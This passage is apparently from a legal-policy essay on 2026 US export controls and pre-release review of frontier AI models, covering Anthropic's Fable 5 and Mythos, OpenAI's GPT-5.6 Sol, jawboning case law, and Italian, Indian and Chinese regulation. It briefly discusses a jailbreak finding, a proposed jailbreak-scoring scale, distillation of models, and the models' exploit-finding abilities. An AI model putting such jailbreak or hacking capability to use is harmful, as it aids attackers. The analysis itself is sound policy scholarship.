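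BIS had also favoured the industry in its advice on cloud services. In 2009 it advised that renting out computing capacity is not subject to the regulations. In 2014 it applied the same view to software that customers use online without downloading, according to DeButts (2014). The opinions were still on the bureau's website in June 2026. The government's best support is a 2011 caveat from BIS that a foreign national's access to controlled software or technology held by a cloud company could still need a licence. But the caveat helps the government only if the model is controlled technology and using it counts as access to that technology.

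Government lawyers could point to distillation, in which someone sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains a rival on the answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. If enough answers amount to a copy, answering looks more like handing over the model. In response, Harvard Law Review compares the answers to object code, the machine-readable form of a program. Skilled people can recover some of the source code from object code, yet the regulations exclude object code from deemed exports. The comparison works well for the engineer in San Francisco but is less useful for the customer in Toronto, because sending object code out of the country can still be an export.

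A better argument for the government is that some individual answers count as technology under export controls. An American engineer who emails a foreign officer instructions for making a controlled weapon has exported them, and the same should be true if a model writes the email. Rozenshtein considers this arguable for answers that help with cyberattacks. The argument would not cover a Canadian's request for help with a contract. To justify cutting off every foreign user, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not separate the dangerous answers from the rest, which the two sides disputed.

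In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate remote use of controlled technology. Mayer Brown treats the bill as a sign that legislators thought BIS lacked this power. The bill is only moderate evidence of this, since legislators also pass bills to remove doubt and the Senate had not acted. The old BIS opinions matter more, because cloud companies had relied on them for years.

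### Did the letter's legal grounds fit?

One of the two provisions Lutnick cited, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses*, lets the bureau require a licence for "specific exports" that might end up with military intelligence services in China, Russia, Venezuela and a few other countries. The listed services include Russia's GRU and North Korea's Reconnaissance General Bureau. Mayer Brown accepts that the model's reported hacking abilities give a factual basis for the concern that it might reach these services, but finds no precedent for using the provision to require a licence for every foreign person in the world.

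The government would stress the word "diversion", which also appears in the regulation. A GRU officer could open an account that appears to be in Toronto. Axios reported that Anthropic was already blocking users in hostile countries, but such a block misses users who disguise their location. The risk of diversion therefore supports a restriction wider than a list of countries. It is a much weaker reason to restrict allied governments or Anthropic's own researchers, whose identities the company knows. BIS also reviews licence applications under this rule with a presumption of denial, which makes sense for sales to the GRU but very little sense for sales to a Canadian law firm.

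The other provision is Section 4817 of Title 50 of the U.S. Code, which covers emerging technologies "essential to the national security". Several departments must first identify the technology through a joint process that includes public comment. The Commerce Secretary can then control it, if necessary through interim measures "such as by informing a person that a license is required". That phrase describes an is-informed letter almost exactly, and is the government's best basis for claiming that it followed Congress's instructions.

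But the words apply to technology that the joint process has already identified. On 18 June two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick whether he had followed that process, in a letter published by Rep. Liccardo's office, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026). Kessler later told the House committee that the order had not gone through interagency review and did not need to, because is-informed letters do not require the sign-off that licences do. That explains why the State, Defense and Energy departments did not have to approve the letter, but not how the models came to be an identified technology. The government could argue that an interim measure by nature comes before the process is complete, but the text does not support that reading very well.

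### A private letter to one company

Is-informed letters are normally secret, often for good reason. If Commerce announces a concern about a chip shipment, the buyer will find another supplier. In June, however, Anthropic's withdrawal of its models was public, and the letter that Bloomberg published on 16 June contained legal citations and instructions for applying for a licence. The secrecy mostly hurt people outside the dispute. Customers found out when the service stopped, and rival developers could not tell whether their models would be next.

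An official told Axios that the government did not regard other models as national security threats because they were below the level Mythos had set, and that any model at or above that level would have to go through the administration. This is a plausible reason for singling out Anthropic, which itself described its model as the most capable at hacking. But an anonymous remark to a reporter is a poor way to announce a standard. The House members wanted to know whether Commerce had tested every developer's models the same way, including those whose weights anyone can download.

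The other explanation is hostility toward Anthropic, which the Pentagon had blacklisted three months earlier. Hegseth celebrated the export order, writing that it showed he had been right to expel the company. But the evidence of retaliation is much weaker here than in the Pentagon case. Hegseth did not sign the letter, the complaint came from one of Anthropic's own investors, and Lutnick lifted the controls without requiring the company to stop criticising anyone.

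Anthropic has proposed making such decisions more predictable with a scale for scoring jailbreaks, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The scale rates a jailbreak on how much it adds to the tools attackers already have, how many kinds of attack it enables, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how hard it is to discover. Amazon's finding would presumably score low on the first measure, since weaker models could do the same things. A government that distrusted the companies' scoring could score jailbreaks itself and publish the threshold.

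### What a judge could have examined

A company would normally challenge an order like this under the Administrative Procedure Act, as Anthropic did in California. But Section 4821 of Title 50 of the U.S. Code exempts most functions under the 2018 statute from that Act, including its public consultation requirement and judicial review provisions. Anthropic therefore could not have argued that Lutnick's decision was arbitrary and capricious merely because he gave no reasons. The previous export law, from 1979, had a similar exemption.

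Courts can still hear claims that officials violated the Constitution, and they can stop an official who plainly exceeds a statute, as the D.C. Circuit held in 1988 in a case under the older law. But the Supreme Court warned in 2025 that claims of the second kind rarely succeed. A judge who thought BIS had merely misread the word "release" might therefore have had to let the order stand.

The constitutional argument would begin with two cases from the 1990s, when the government restricted the export of encryption software. In the first, Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written, and officials told him he needed a licence. A Ninth Circuit panel ruled for him 2–1 in *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999). The majority held that cryptographers express ideas in source code, and that the licensing rules unlawfully restrained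 speech because they gave officials unlimited discretion and did not give applicants prompt access to a court. The opinion is not binding, because the Ninth Circuit withdrew it to rehear the case. The government then relaxed the rules, and the rehearing never took place.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs online for his course on computers and the law. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit agreed that the First Amendment protects source code, because programmers use it to exchange ideas. But the court said that judges may consider what the code can do when weighing the government's interest in controlling it, so a program for breaking into hospital computers would get less protection than one that illustrates a lecture.

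Neither case fits Fable 5 closely. Bernstein and Junger wanted other people to read their code, whereas Anthropic keeps its code private and sells the model's answers. Those answers look more like ordinary speech than any program does, though they may not be Anthropic's own speech. The Supreme Court held in 2020 that foreign organisations abroad have no First Amendment rights, so a challenger would do better to rely on the rights of users inside the United States. *Bernstein*'s procedural reasoning applies more easily, because Lutnick required a licence without stating criteria or a deadline for a decision.

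Section 4817 also protects speech by barring the Secretary from using it to control "informational materials", a category that sanctions law exempts so that books, films and similar works can cross borders. A customer's lawsuit argued that this category covered Fable 5. Even if it did, the exception limits only Section 4817, and Lutnick could have used the military intelligence rule instead. Harvard Law Review suggests another argument against the control, that the regulations do not cover software its owner has widely distributed. Anthropic would have found it awkward to argue both that it had distributed the model to millions of people and that using the model releases nothing.

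### Why no court ruled

Lutnick named the laws he was relying on, which neither Trump nor Hegseth had done in their February posts. But his letter does poorly on most of the other questions that separate a lawful request from an arbitrary command. Anthropic could not have learned from any published standard that a partial jailbreak could take its product off the market. The letter gave no reasons, officials described their evidence to the company only orally, and Anthropic had to infer which report had prompted the order. Its hearing before the order consisted of phone calls on a Friday. The later talks were fuller and changed the outcome, but the department that issued the order also judged the reply, and the exemption from the Administrative Procedure Act left little for a court to review.

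The letter does better on whether Anthropic could refuse without unrelated punishment. When the company refused the request to withdraw the models, the government ordered it to restrict them and did not threaten its other business. The penalties in the letter were those Congress had set for violating export law.

Anthropic complied and negotiated. The only known challenge came from Legion LegalTech, an American company that had built its product on Fable 5 and had staff in Canada. It sued in the federal court in Washington on 23 June, asking the court to cancel the order and arguing that it exceeded the government's powers under the export statute (MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026)). Seven days later Lutnick withdrew the controls, and Legion regained access and dropped the case (Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export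 Controls in Law360* (2026)).

Courts generally do not decide disputes that have ended, but they make an exception when the government voluntarily stops the challenged action and could easily resume it. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose controls, which would have given Legion a decent argument for that exception. But a small company that can work again has little reason to pay for a test case. Future orders may end the same way, since a developer that is losing customers will usually prefer a quick settlement to a ruling. Kessler has told the House committee that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they do not take part in the President's voluntary scheme for sharing new models before release.

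## Requests that are called voluntary

The scheme Kessler mentioned comes from an executive order Trump signed on 2 June 2026, ten days before Lutnick's letter to Anthropic. The order invites developers to show the government their most capable models before release, but no statute requires them to. By the end of the month, OpenAI had dropped its planned open launch of a new model because officials asked it to.

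### The order of 2 June

Trump had called off the signing of an earlier version because he did not want the government to slow innovation, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The version he signed, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, is mostly about defending computer systems against hackers who use AI. The part on new models gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to create a testing process and a framework for sharing models.

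The tests measure how good a model is at hacking, and they are classified. The NSA's director uses them to decide which models are "covered frontier models". The order contains no other definition, so a developer may have to ask the government whether its model is covered.

The agencies had to design the framework with the developers. Under it, a company could give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days. It could also work with officials to choose "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure, to receive the model early. Under the order, the 30 days lead up to the release to those partners, although news reports usually describe them as leading up to public release. The order doesn't limit how long the public then has to wait.

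Trump's order also states that nothing in that part of it authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. But officials still have any powers that other laws give them, such as export controls. Another clause says the order gives nobody a right to enforce it against the government, so a company that thought officials were running a licensing scheme could not sue them for breaking the order.

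Anthropic and OpenAI had already agreed to give a Commerce Department agency access to their major models for testing before and after release, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Under the June order, intelligence officials decide which models matter most, and the government helps choose who uses them first.

### The unpublished framework

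On 3 August an unnamed White House official told reporters that the framework was finished, but would not describe it. The official said that just because something is unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The remark, first reported by Axios, appears in Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), which opened a lawsuit to obtain the framework's text. Only participating companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia, may see the framework, according to an account the AI Now Institute published. CBS News noted that neither the administration nor the companies have to publish the results of a review, or even say that one took place.

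On 7 August, Protect Democracy, a non-profit that often sues over executive power, asked four agencies for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act. It sued on 1 September. A first batch of 132 pages arrived within two weeks and revealed very little, according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026). The group then narrowed its request to the framework's text, the terms for joining GOLD EAGLE (a clearinghouse for software flaws set up under the same order), the names of the trusted partners, and the legal authority for both programmes.

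The administration declined to hand over the key documents, despite an agreement it had reached with the group in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. In a letter of 30 October, it withheld all 30 records that the agencies had found, 60 pages in total. According to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), the accompanying index lists a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July, and a May draft of an executive order on AI security, which includes a discussion of legal authority with the Justice Department. The other 28 records are messages to AI companies, sent between 25 June and 17 September, naming partners cleared for early access to a covered model. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the refusal by 6 November.

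The government has a fair argument for keeping some of this secret. A published threshold would tell foreign hackers which abilities worry the NSA, and a developer could train a model to score just below it. The partners' names came from the companies' confidential customer lists, and releasing them would show thieves which firms hold a powerful hacking tool. But Protect Democracy said it was not asking for the classified tests, and these reasons hardly justify withholding the whole description of a procedure. The national security exemption also covers only properly classified information, and the official in August had implied that the framework was unclassified. The agencies may have classified it since. Alternatively, parts of it may repeat the secret thresholds, in which case the agencies would normally have to release the rest.

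The May draft is the only record the government cited on legal authority. An agency needs no special statute to examine a model that a company offers it, so this is not suspicious if the scheme really is voluntary. If the scheme is compulsory in practice, the lack of a statute is a serious problem.

### The GPT-5.6 release

OpenAI announced the GPT-5.6 series, whose most capable model is Sol, on 26 June, five weeks before the framework was ready. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), the company wrote that it had shown officials its plans and the models' abilities before the launch. "At their request", it was starting with a small group of trusted partners and had told the government who they were. Sam Altman, its chief executive, called this "bad news" in a post that appears in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The company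 had been planning an "open access launch".

ChatGPT users had to wait, and it is unclear who chose the partners. OpenAI's wording suggests that it picked them and informed the government. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* describes them as government-approved organisations. The index of withheld records gives some support to the second version, since it refers to partners "cleared" for access and the earliest message dates from the day before the preview. But that message might have concerned Anthropic's Mythos 5 instead, because Lutnick let some partners back onto that model the day OpenAI began its preview.

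Officials never published their reasons for the request, but OpenAI's own tests suggest that Sol's hacking ability was one. Sol roughly matched Anthropic's Mythos Preview on a test of exploiting software flaws while producing about a third as much text, and an official had already told Axios that any model at the Mythos level would have to go through the administration. OpenAI reported that Sol had found bugs in the Chromium and Firefox browsers but had not built a complete working attack by itself. It also warned that such tests cannot capture every way people might use the model.

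The company accepted the arrangement because it thought this was "the strongest path to broader availability", but it did not want this kind of government access process to become "the long-term default". It objected that the process kept the best tools from ordinary users, businesses and the people who defend computer systems. It said it was working with the administration on a repeatable process for later models.

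On 8 July, twelve days after the preview began, Axios reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI for a broad launch. In September the company submitted its next major model, Astra, for review. Altman called the process "productive" and told Axios that working closely with government testers would become more important as models improved.

Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, called the June approvals an "opaque, almost vibes-based system", PYMNTS reported. He blamed the government for dismissing the risks and therefore hiring no experts in advance.

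### Does this amount to licensing?

A licence is permission to do something that would be unlawful without it. The June order creates no such requirement on paper, but writers on both left and right argue that the administration has created one in practice. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) made this argument on the day OpenAI began its preview. Adam Conner made it at greater length for the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, and returned to it in October in *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), on the legal site Lawfare. He considers the powers a licensing office would have and concludes that the White House is using each of them.

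Like a licensing office, the NSA sets a standard, but only for which models come under review. It decides which models are covered using tests that the public cannot see. There is no public evidence that a covered model must then pass anything, but because of the secrecy, a pass mark cannot be ruled out.

The government also decides who may have the product. The messages naming cleared partners are good evidence for this, although the names seem to have come from lists the companies supplied. Conner worries that a President could secretly give his own party early access to a new model during an election and refuse it to the other. He has no evidence that this has happened, but if it did, an unpublished list would hide it.

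The office then decides when the public may buy. OpenAI waited for the administration's consent before launching broadly. This shows that the company wanted consent, but not what officials would have done if it had launched without it.

So the argument depends on whether a company can refuse. Conner thinks the June order against Anthropic settled that question, because every later request now carries an implied threat. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* quotes a White House official who described the export controls to Politico as "a last resort". By that account, the order came after Anthropic turned down a request. The best reply to Conner is that Anthropic had refused to deal with a reported flaw in a model already on sale, while OpenAI's models had no reported flaw. Kessler's remark to Congress in July weakens that reply, because he linked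 his bureau's tools to participation in the voluntary scheme itself.

The scheme's defenders point out that a developer who skips the review commits no offence. Just Security argued that the administration could not have created a compulsory permit without existing statutory authority or a new act of Congress, and that courts would quickly block any attempt. The Congressional Research Service also treated refusal as possible, warning in July that the framework would have gaps if major developers declined to join.

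Companies also benefit from taking part. The NSA knows a great deal about how foreign intelligence services attack computers, and a developer would much rather hear about a dangerous weakness from a government tester than from a criminal. Partners who run power stations or banks can repair their systems before attackers get the same model. One Council on Foreign Relations expert who assessed the order called it a good start, though he wanted a more robust policy. But a company may face probing questions about its training data and model design, and the Congressional Research Service notes that a government store of such details would attract hackers.

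How voluntary the scheme is can depend on the company. A start-up whose model is far below the threshold can ignore it. "Voluntary" seems a poor description for OpenAI or Anthropic, because refusal risks an order that could take a main product off the market within hours. Anthropic had also promised early access when Lutnick lifted the controls on its models. But "licensing" makes the arrangement sound slightly more protective than it is, since an ordinary licensing law would give the applicant published criteria, a deadline for the decision and usually an appeal. Conner accepts that a government may need to restrict a dangerous model, and wants Congress to supply those protections.

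The requests have grown since the summer. In September the Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give their newest models to the British government's AI testing institute until American testers had finished, according to a Politico report relayed in Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. A senior official called this "our policy with every new frontier model", which makes the request hard to tell apart from a rule. Anthropic did not provide its Mythos 5.1 model to the institute, saying that only a set of American organisations had it. The institute did test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release.

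### When persuasion becomes coercion

Lawyers call this informal pressure jawboning. Officials may criticise, warn or plead with a company, because persuasion is part of governing. The First Amendment bars them from threatening a company to suppress speech they could not lawfully ban.

The Supreme Court distinguished advice from coercion in *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963). Rhode Island had a commission that looked for books unsuitable for young people. It could not ban a book or punish a seller, but it sent distributors lists of objectionable titles, thanked them in advance for their cooperation, and reminded them that it could recommend prosecutions. A police officer would then visit to ask what they had done. One large distributor stopped filling orders for the listed books and returned unsold copies. Four paperback publishers sued. The state said the commission only gave advice, which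 anyone was free to ignore. The Court held that people do not lightly ignore "thinly veiled threats" of prosecution, and that the scheme was censorship without any of the safeguards of a trial.

*National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024) concerned a regulator's alleged pressure on insurers. Maria Vullo ran New York's financial regulator at the time of the 2018 school shooting in Parkland, Florida. According to the NRA, a gun rights group, she met executives of the insurance market Lloyd's, which had broken state insurance rules, and told them that her department would be less interested in those violations if Lloyd's stopped insuring gun groups. The Supreme Court unanimously allowed the lawsuit to continue. Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote that Vullo could condemn the NRA forcefully but could not use her regulatory power to make others punish it for its views. The justices had to assume that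 the NRA's account was true, so they did not find that Vullo had done this. A lower court later dismissed the claim against her because the law had not clearly prohibited such conduct in 2018.

Courts ask whether a reasonable person would understand the official, in context, to be threatening a penalty. Sotomayor discussed four factors that lower courts use to answer that: the official's words and tone, the official's power over the target, whether the target perceived a threat, and whether the official referred to consequences for refusing. No factor decides a case alone, and a threat does not have to be explicit.

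In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the Court did not apply those factors. Two states and five social media users claimed that the Biden administration had pressed platforms such as Facebook to remove posts about Covid-19 and elections. Officials had sent the platforms angry emails and talked publicly about changing the law that protects them from lawsuits. The Court held, six to three, that none of the plaintiffs had standing, which requires an injury of their own that the defendants caused and the court could remedy. Justice Amy Coney Barrett reasoned that the platforms had their own reasons to remove posts and had started doing so before much of the pressure. Because the users wanted an order against further pressure, they also had to show that officials would probably harm them in future. Justice Samuel Alito, dissenting, thought that one user had standing and that the White House had coerced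 Facebook.

### Testing the GPT-5.6 request

The Lloyd's meeting, as the NRA described it, is a useful comparison because the Supreme Court thought it would amount to coercion.

| Factor | Lloyd's, 2018, as the NRA alleged | OpenAI, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Words and tone | A private offer to go easy on violations | A "request", in OpenAI's words; the officials' own words are not public |
| Power over the target | The regulator could investigate and fine insurers | Commerce could require an export licence at once, by letter |
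| Perceived threat | Lloyd's agreed to cut its business with gun groups | OpenAI changed its launch, but described its position as voluntary |
| Consequences of refusal | Enforcement of the insurance rules | None mentioned publicly; Commerce had acted against Anthropic two weeks earlier |

OpenAI's strongest argument is the officials' power. It should not matter much if the caller worked at the White House and could not sign an export order. The Rhode Island commission could not prosecute anyone either, and the Supreme Court looked at the police and prosecutors behind it.

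The evidence of a perceived threat is mixed. Fortune reported that OpenAI contrasted its own position with Anthropic's, and OpenAI had a reason besides fear to agree, because it wanted to help design the framework. But OpenAI called its launch plan "bad news," so the plan was not what it would have chosen. Its remark about the strongest path to broader availability also implies that refusing would have led to a worse outcome. A judge would want to know whether OpenAI inferred this from the news about Anthropic or heard it from an official.

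The remaining question is whether the request threatened consequences, and the public evidence on that is thin. If a recent order against one company made every later request to its rivals a threat, regulators could hardly speak to an industry after enforcing the law against one of its members. The timing still matters, because both requests concerned hacking ability and the same voluntary order was in the background. But without a statement like the one Vullo allegedly made to Lloyd's, I expect most judges would call the June request persuasion.

 

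OpenAI would also have to show that officials were suppressing speech. The government would say it was checking a product for a dangerous ability, regardless of what opinions the model might express. OpenAI could answer that the delay kept millions of people from using a system that mostly writes text. Courts have not settled the point, and Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, calls it unclear whether even a model's weights are speech. OpenAI's claim would be much stronger if officials had asked for changes to what the model says about politics. Conner fears officials could secretly require such changes as a condition of release, though he offers no example.

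### Why companies do not sue

A company that complies with a request has no government order to ask a court to cancel. In June, for example, the published decision to limit GPT-5.6 was OpenAI's own. If officials make the request by phone, the company has to prove what they said, and they may remember the call differently.

Suing would also have taken OpenAI longer than waiting. Anthropic needed 17 days to win its first injunction against the Pentagon, which was quick, while OpenAI got its go-ahead in 12. After a lawsuit, OpenAI would have had to bring its next model to the same officials, who also influence which partners get early access and whether a problem is settled by talking or leads to an export order. Even a company with a good case may reasonably decide that its relationship with those officials is worth more than twelve days of sales.

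Customers have less to lose than developers from challenging the government, but *Murthy* makes it difficult for them to establish standing. A software firm that could not use GPT-5.6 in June would have to show that officials, rather than OpenAI's own caution, caused its exclusion. Altman's post about the open launch would help its case, but OpenAI's announcement would weaken it, because it also attributed the "phased release" to the model's new abilities and the limits of testing. After 8 July, the firm would also have to show that another delay was likely. *The Once And Future Fable #5*, by thezvi, reports that Dean Ball, a former Trump White House adviser on AI, has asked who outside the labs has standing to bring First Amendment cases about AI models. *Bantam Books* is an encouraging precedent because the publishers won even though the commission had pressured a distributor. But they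 were defending their own books, while a customer waiting for a model would have to rely on a right to receive speech.

Damages are also hard to win. The Supreme Court held in 2022 that people cannot sue federal officials personally for damages over First Amendment retaliation unless Congress allows it, and it would probably rule the same way on coercion.

Protect Democracy avoids most of these obstacles because anyone may sue an agency that refuses their request for records. Its lawsuit cannot end the review scheme, but the 28 messages to AI companies could show whether officials were confirming the companies' choices or giving them instructions. A judge may read withheld documents in private before deciding whether the agencies must release them.

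## Orders made under general rules: cases outside the United States

American officials review new AI models under a framework they will not publish, and no statute requires developers to take part. Governments elsewhere have made similar demands under published rules. These let a company see which law an official is relying on, the first of the six questions that separate a lawful request from an arbitrary command. Published rules do less to ensure a fair hearing or an independent judge.

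### Italy's orders against ChatGPT and DeepSeek

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs how organisations handle personal data. Each member state has an authority that enforces it, and Article 58 lets that authority order a company to limit or stop its use of such data. Italy's authority, the Garante, used this power against OpenAI on 30 March 2023, four months after ChatGPT's release and ten days after a data breach that the press had reported.

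The Garante's president signed the order alone under an urgency rule, and his colleagues ratified it on 8 April. He objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for training on personal data. The authority's *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024) lists two other grounds: ChatGPT gave out inaccurate information about people, and it had no age check although OpenAI meant it for users over 13.

According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, the order covered only the personal data of people in Italy, and OpenAI itself then blocked Italian users. Anthropic itself likewise switched off Fable 5 in June 2026.

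OpenAI offered to talk within days, and the two sides met by video on 5 April. On 11 April the Garante set out its terms in its *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023). It would suspend the block once OpenAI had carried out seven measures, all due by 30 April. The company had to explain publicly how it trained its models on people's data, including the data of people who had never used ChatGPT. It had to let them object, and correct false statements about them or, if that was technically impossible, erase their data. To justify training on users' data, OpenAI had to rely on their consent or its "legitimate interest" instead of its contract with them, and let them opt out if it chose legitimate interest. Users also had to state their age before entering.

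OpenAI also had to run an information campaign in the Italian media by 15 May and propose a proper age verification system by 31 May.

ChatGPT returned to Italy on 28 April. IAPP's *Garante permits reactivation of ChatGPT in Italy* reports that OpenAI had promised to make its privacy policy easier to find and to give EU citizens a new form for keeping their data out of training. OpenAI got its hearing after the order against it, as Anthropic did in June 2026. But OpenAI also got a dated, public list of what it had to do, while the commitments Lutnick obtained from Anthropic were much vaguer.

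The investigation continued after the service came back. In November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month information campaign. It found, among other things, that the company had not reported the data breach and had not identified a legal basis before it began training. OpenAI appealed to the civil court in Rome. In March 2025 Judge Damiana Colla suspended the fine on condition that OpenAI guarantee the full amount, and on 18 March 2026 she annulled the whole decision (Tribunale di Roma, 2026).

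Colla ruled that the wrong authority had decided the case. Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", a company that handles data across borders answers mainly to the authority of the country where it has its main or only EU establishment. OpenAI had opened an Irish subsidiary, and Ireland's authority formally recognised it on 15 February 2024, twenty days after the Garante brought its charges. The Garante argued that the violations were complete by then and that it therefore kept jurisdiction. Colla found no legal basis for that distinction. Under a 2019 opinion of the European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the national authorities, a pending case moves to the new lead authority unless a final decision has already been made. She added that the Garante's approach would force a court to examine the violations before deciding which authority could punish them.

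PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* reports that the legal scholars Theodore Christakis and Giulio Monga pointed out that the judge never considered whether OpenAI had broken the GDPR. Christakis had earlier written, in the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), that the findings were "difficult to contest on the merits". He also noted that the Garante had yet to decide whether to appeal, and that no other European authority had issued a final decision about ChatGPT's launch.

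OpenAI won because the rules on jurisdiction were public and a judge applied them. But her ruling did not concern the order that had taken ChatGPT offline three years earlier. By the time she ruled, OpenAI had long since changed its product, which Christakis attributes to the 2023 block rather than the fine.

The Garante's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025) describes a much shorter exchange with the Chinese company DeepSeek. The Garante sent the company questions about its chatbot on 28 January 2025. DeepSeek replied the next day that it had not entered the Italian market and had no plans to, that it had removed its app from Italian app stores, and that the GDPR did not apply to it. On 30 January the Garante found that the website still worked in Italy and that registered users could log in. That day it applied the GDPR, which covers foreign companies that offer services to people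 in the EU, and ordered a "definitive limitation" on the use of Italians' data.

The authority cited several breaches. It said DeepSeek's privacy policy was only in English and did not give a legal ground for each use of data. It also said the company stored the data in China without the required safeguards, had no representative in the EU and had not answered the authority's main questions. Disobeying the order is a crime, and a foreign company has sixty days to challenge the order in court.

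The Garante called the limitation definitive, but adopted it "as a matter of urgency" before finishing its investigation and set no conditions for DeepSeek's return. This is understandable, since a regulator can hardly negotiate with a company that denies being subject to the law, and each day of delay sent more data to China. Still, two days is very little time for a permanent measure, and the order shows signs of haste. It dates DeepSeek's privacy policy to 5 December 2025, more than ten months after the order itself.

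Christakis described the ban as still in place in March 2026. DeepSeek has been more willing to deal with Italy's competition authority, which also protects consumers. In January 2026 the authority closed a case about missing warnings that the chatbot may produce false information, after the company made binding commitments (Reuters' *Italy closes probe into DeepSeek after commitments to warn of AI ‘hallucination’* (2026)).

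### India's advisory of March 2024

India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) wrote to internet platforms on 1 March 2024, as the country prepared for a general election. The letter, *Due diligence by Intermediaries / Platforms under the Information Technology Act, 2000* (2024), required platforms to get the "explicit permission of the Government of India" before offering Indian users an "under-testing" or "unreliable" AI model, to label the model's answers as possibly unreliable, and to report to MeitY within fifteen days.

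The letter was an "advisory" with ambiguous language. The ministry "advised" and "requested" the platforms to comply, but it wanted them to do so immediately and reminded them that breaking the underlying act or rules could lead to prosecution.

In the commentary *Analysis*, the Indian lawyer Tripathy (2024) notes that the ministry cited no specific provision as its authority. The letter drew on rules that require platforms to take care over what users post, and Tripathy thought the permission requirement arguably went beyond the act under which those rules were made. The ministry also had not defined "unreliable" or said how to apply for permission. Even the most widely used models make mistakes, so the word could have covered every model. A junior minister then said on social media that the advisory applied only to large platforms, but his posts had no legal force.

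On 15 March the ministry replaced the advisory with one that kept the labels and dropped the permission requirement. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) attributes the withdrawal to sharp criticism and reports that the replacement was still in force that November. Nachiappan (2024), in *India's Nimble AI Approach*, considers the quick reversal a sign of agility. Correcting the mistake in two weeks did less damage than defending it in court for two years would have. But officials could drop the requirement so easily because they had imposed it without any legislative step, and they could have brought it back the same way.

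In March 2026 the ministry proposed a rule that would make such letters binding. Its advisories had served as guidance "without explicit legal consequences", according to Reuters' *Govt proposes IT rule changes to make advisories binding on tech platforms* (2026). Under the draft rule, a platform that ignored one could lose its safe harbour, the legal protection against liability for what its users post. TaxGuru, a legal commentary site, notes that each direction would have to be in writing, state its legal basis and define its scope, but that no independent body would review it before it became binding. Human Rights Watch objects in *India Proposed Rules to Expand Online Censorship* (2026) that platforms would have to obey a wide range of executive documents, where the law had required a court order or a government notification.

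The proposal had still not taken effect in August, when an official told Hindustan Times that the ministry might bring in this part separately (*MeitY set to notify portion of IT Rules for stricter compliances*). The ministry also planned a schedule showing which advisories are mandatory, which would remove the ambiguity that arose in 2024. Dhruv Garg, a policy adviser quoted by the paper, said that subordinate rules must stay within the "four corners" of the act that authorises them. If he is right, publishing the rule would not by itself give the ministry the power to license AI models.

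A published rule can give a court grounds to quash a government order, as an Indian case unrelated to AI shows. On 5 October 2026 the Punjab and Haryana High Court quashed a government notice that had led Meta to block a news company's Facebook page. The rules require an officer of at least the rank of deputy inspector general to issue such notices, but a more junior officer had issued this one, Hindustan Times' *Tell users about takedown notices* reports. The court also held that the affected user must receive a copy of the notice. On 30 November the ministry issued another advisory, asking platforms to start telling users about notices.

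### China: registration before release

In July 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, and six other departments published the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which took effect on 15 August. The final text was milder in some respects than the draft the regulator had released for comment in April. It exempts companies that develop models without offering them to the public in mainland China.

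Article 17 requires providers of services with "public opinion attributes" or the capacity to mobilise society to carry out a security assessment and register their algorithms with the regulator. This wording is broad enough to cover almost any public chatbot. In practice, a developer applies to the provincial office, which examines the model before the national regulator decides. Baidu opened its Ernie Bot to the general public on 31 August 2023, after receiving approval. By the end of 2024 the regulator had registered 302 services, and it publishes their names.

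Developers also know a good deal about the test. A technical document from February 2024 lists 31 kinds of risk and requires developers to prepare at least 2,000 test questions. They must also prepare at least 500 more that the model should refuse, and it must refuse 95% of them. American developers have no comparable public information about the NSA's tests.

Article 4 of the rules requires generated content to uphold "core socialist values" and forbids content that incites people to subvert state power. Officials decide what these terms mean in each case, so a developer has good reason to train its model to avoid politics altogether. But the Chinese government can say that it announced its values openly and applies them to every company, which counts in its favour on Raz's account of the rule of law.

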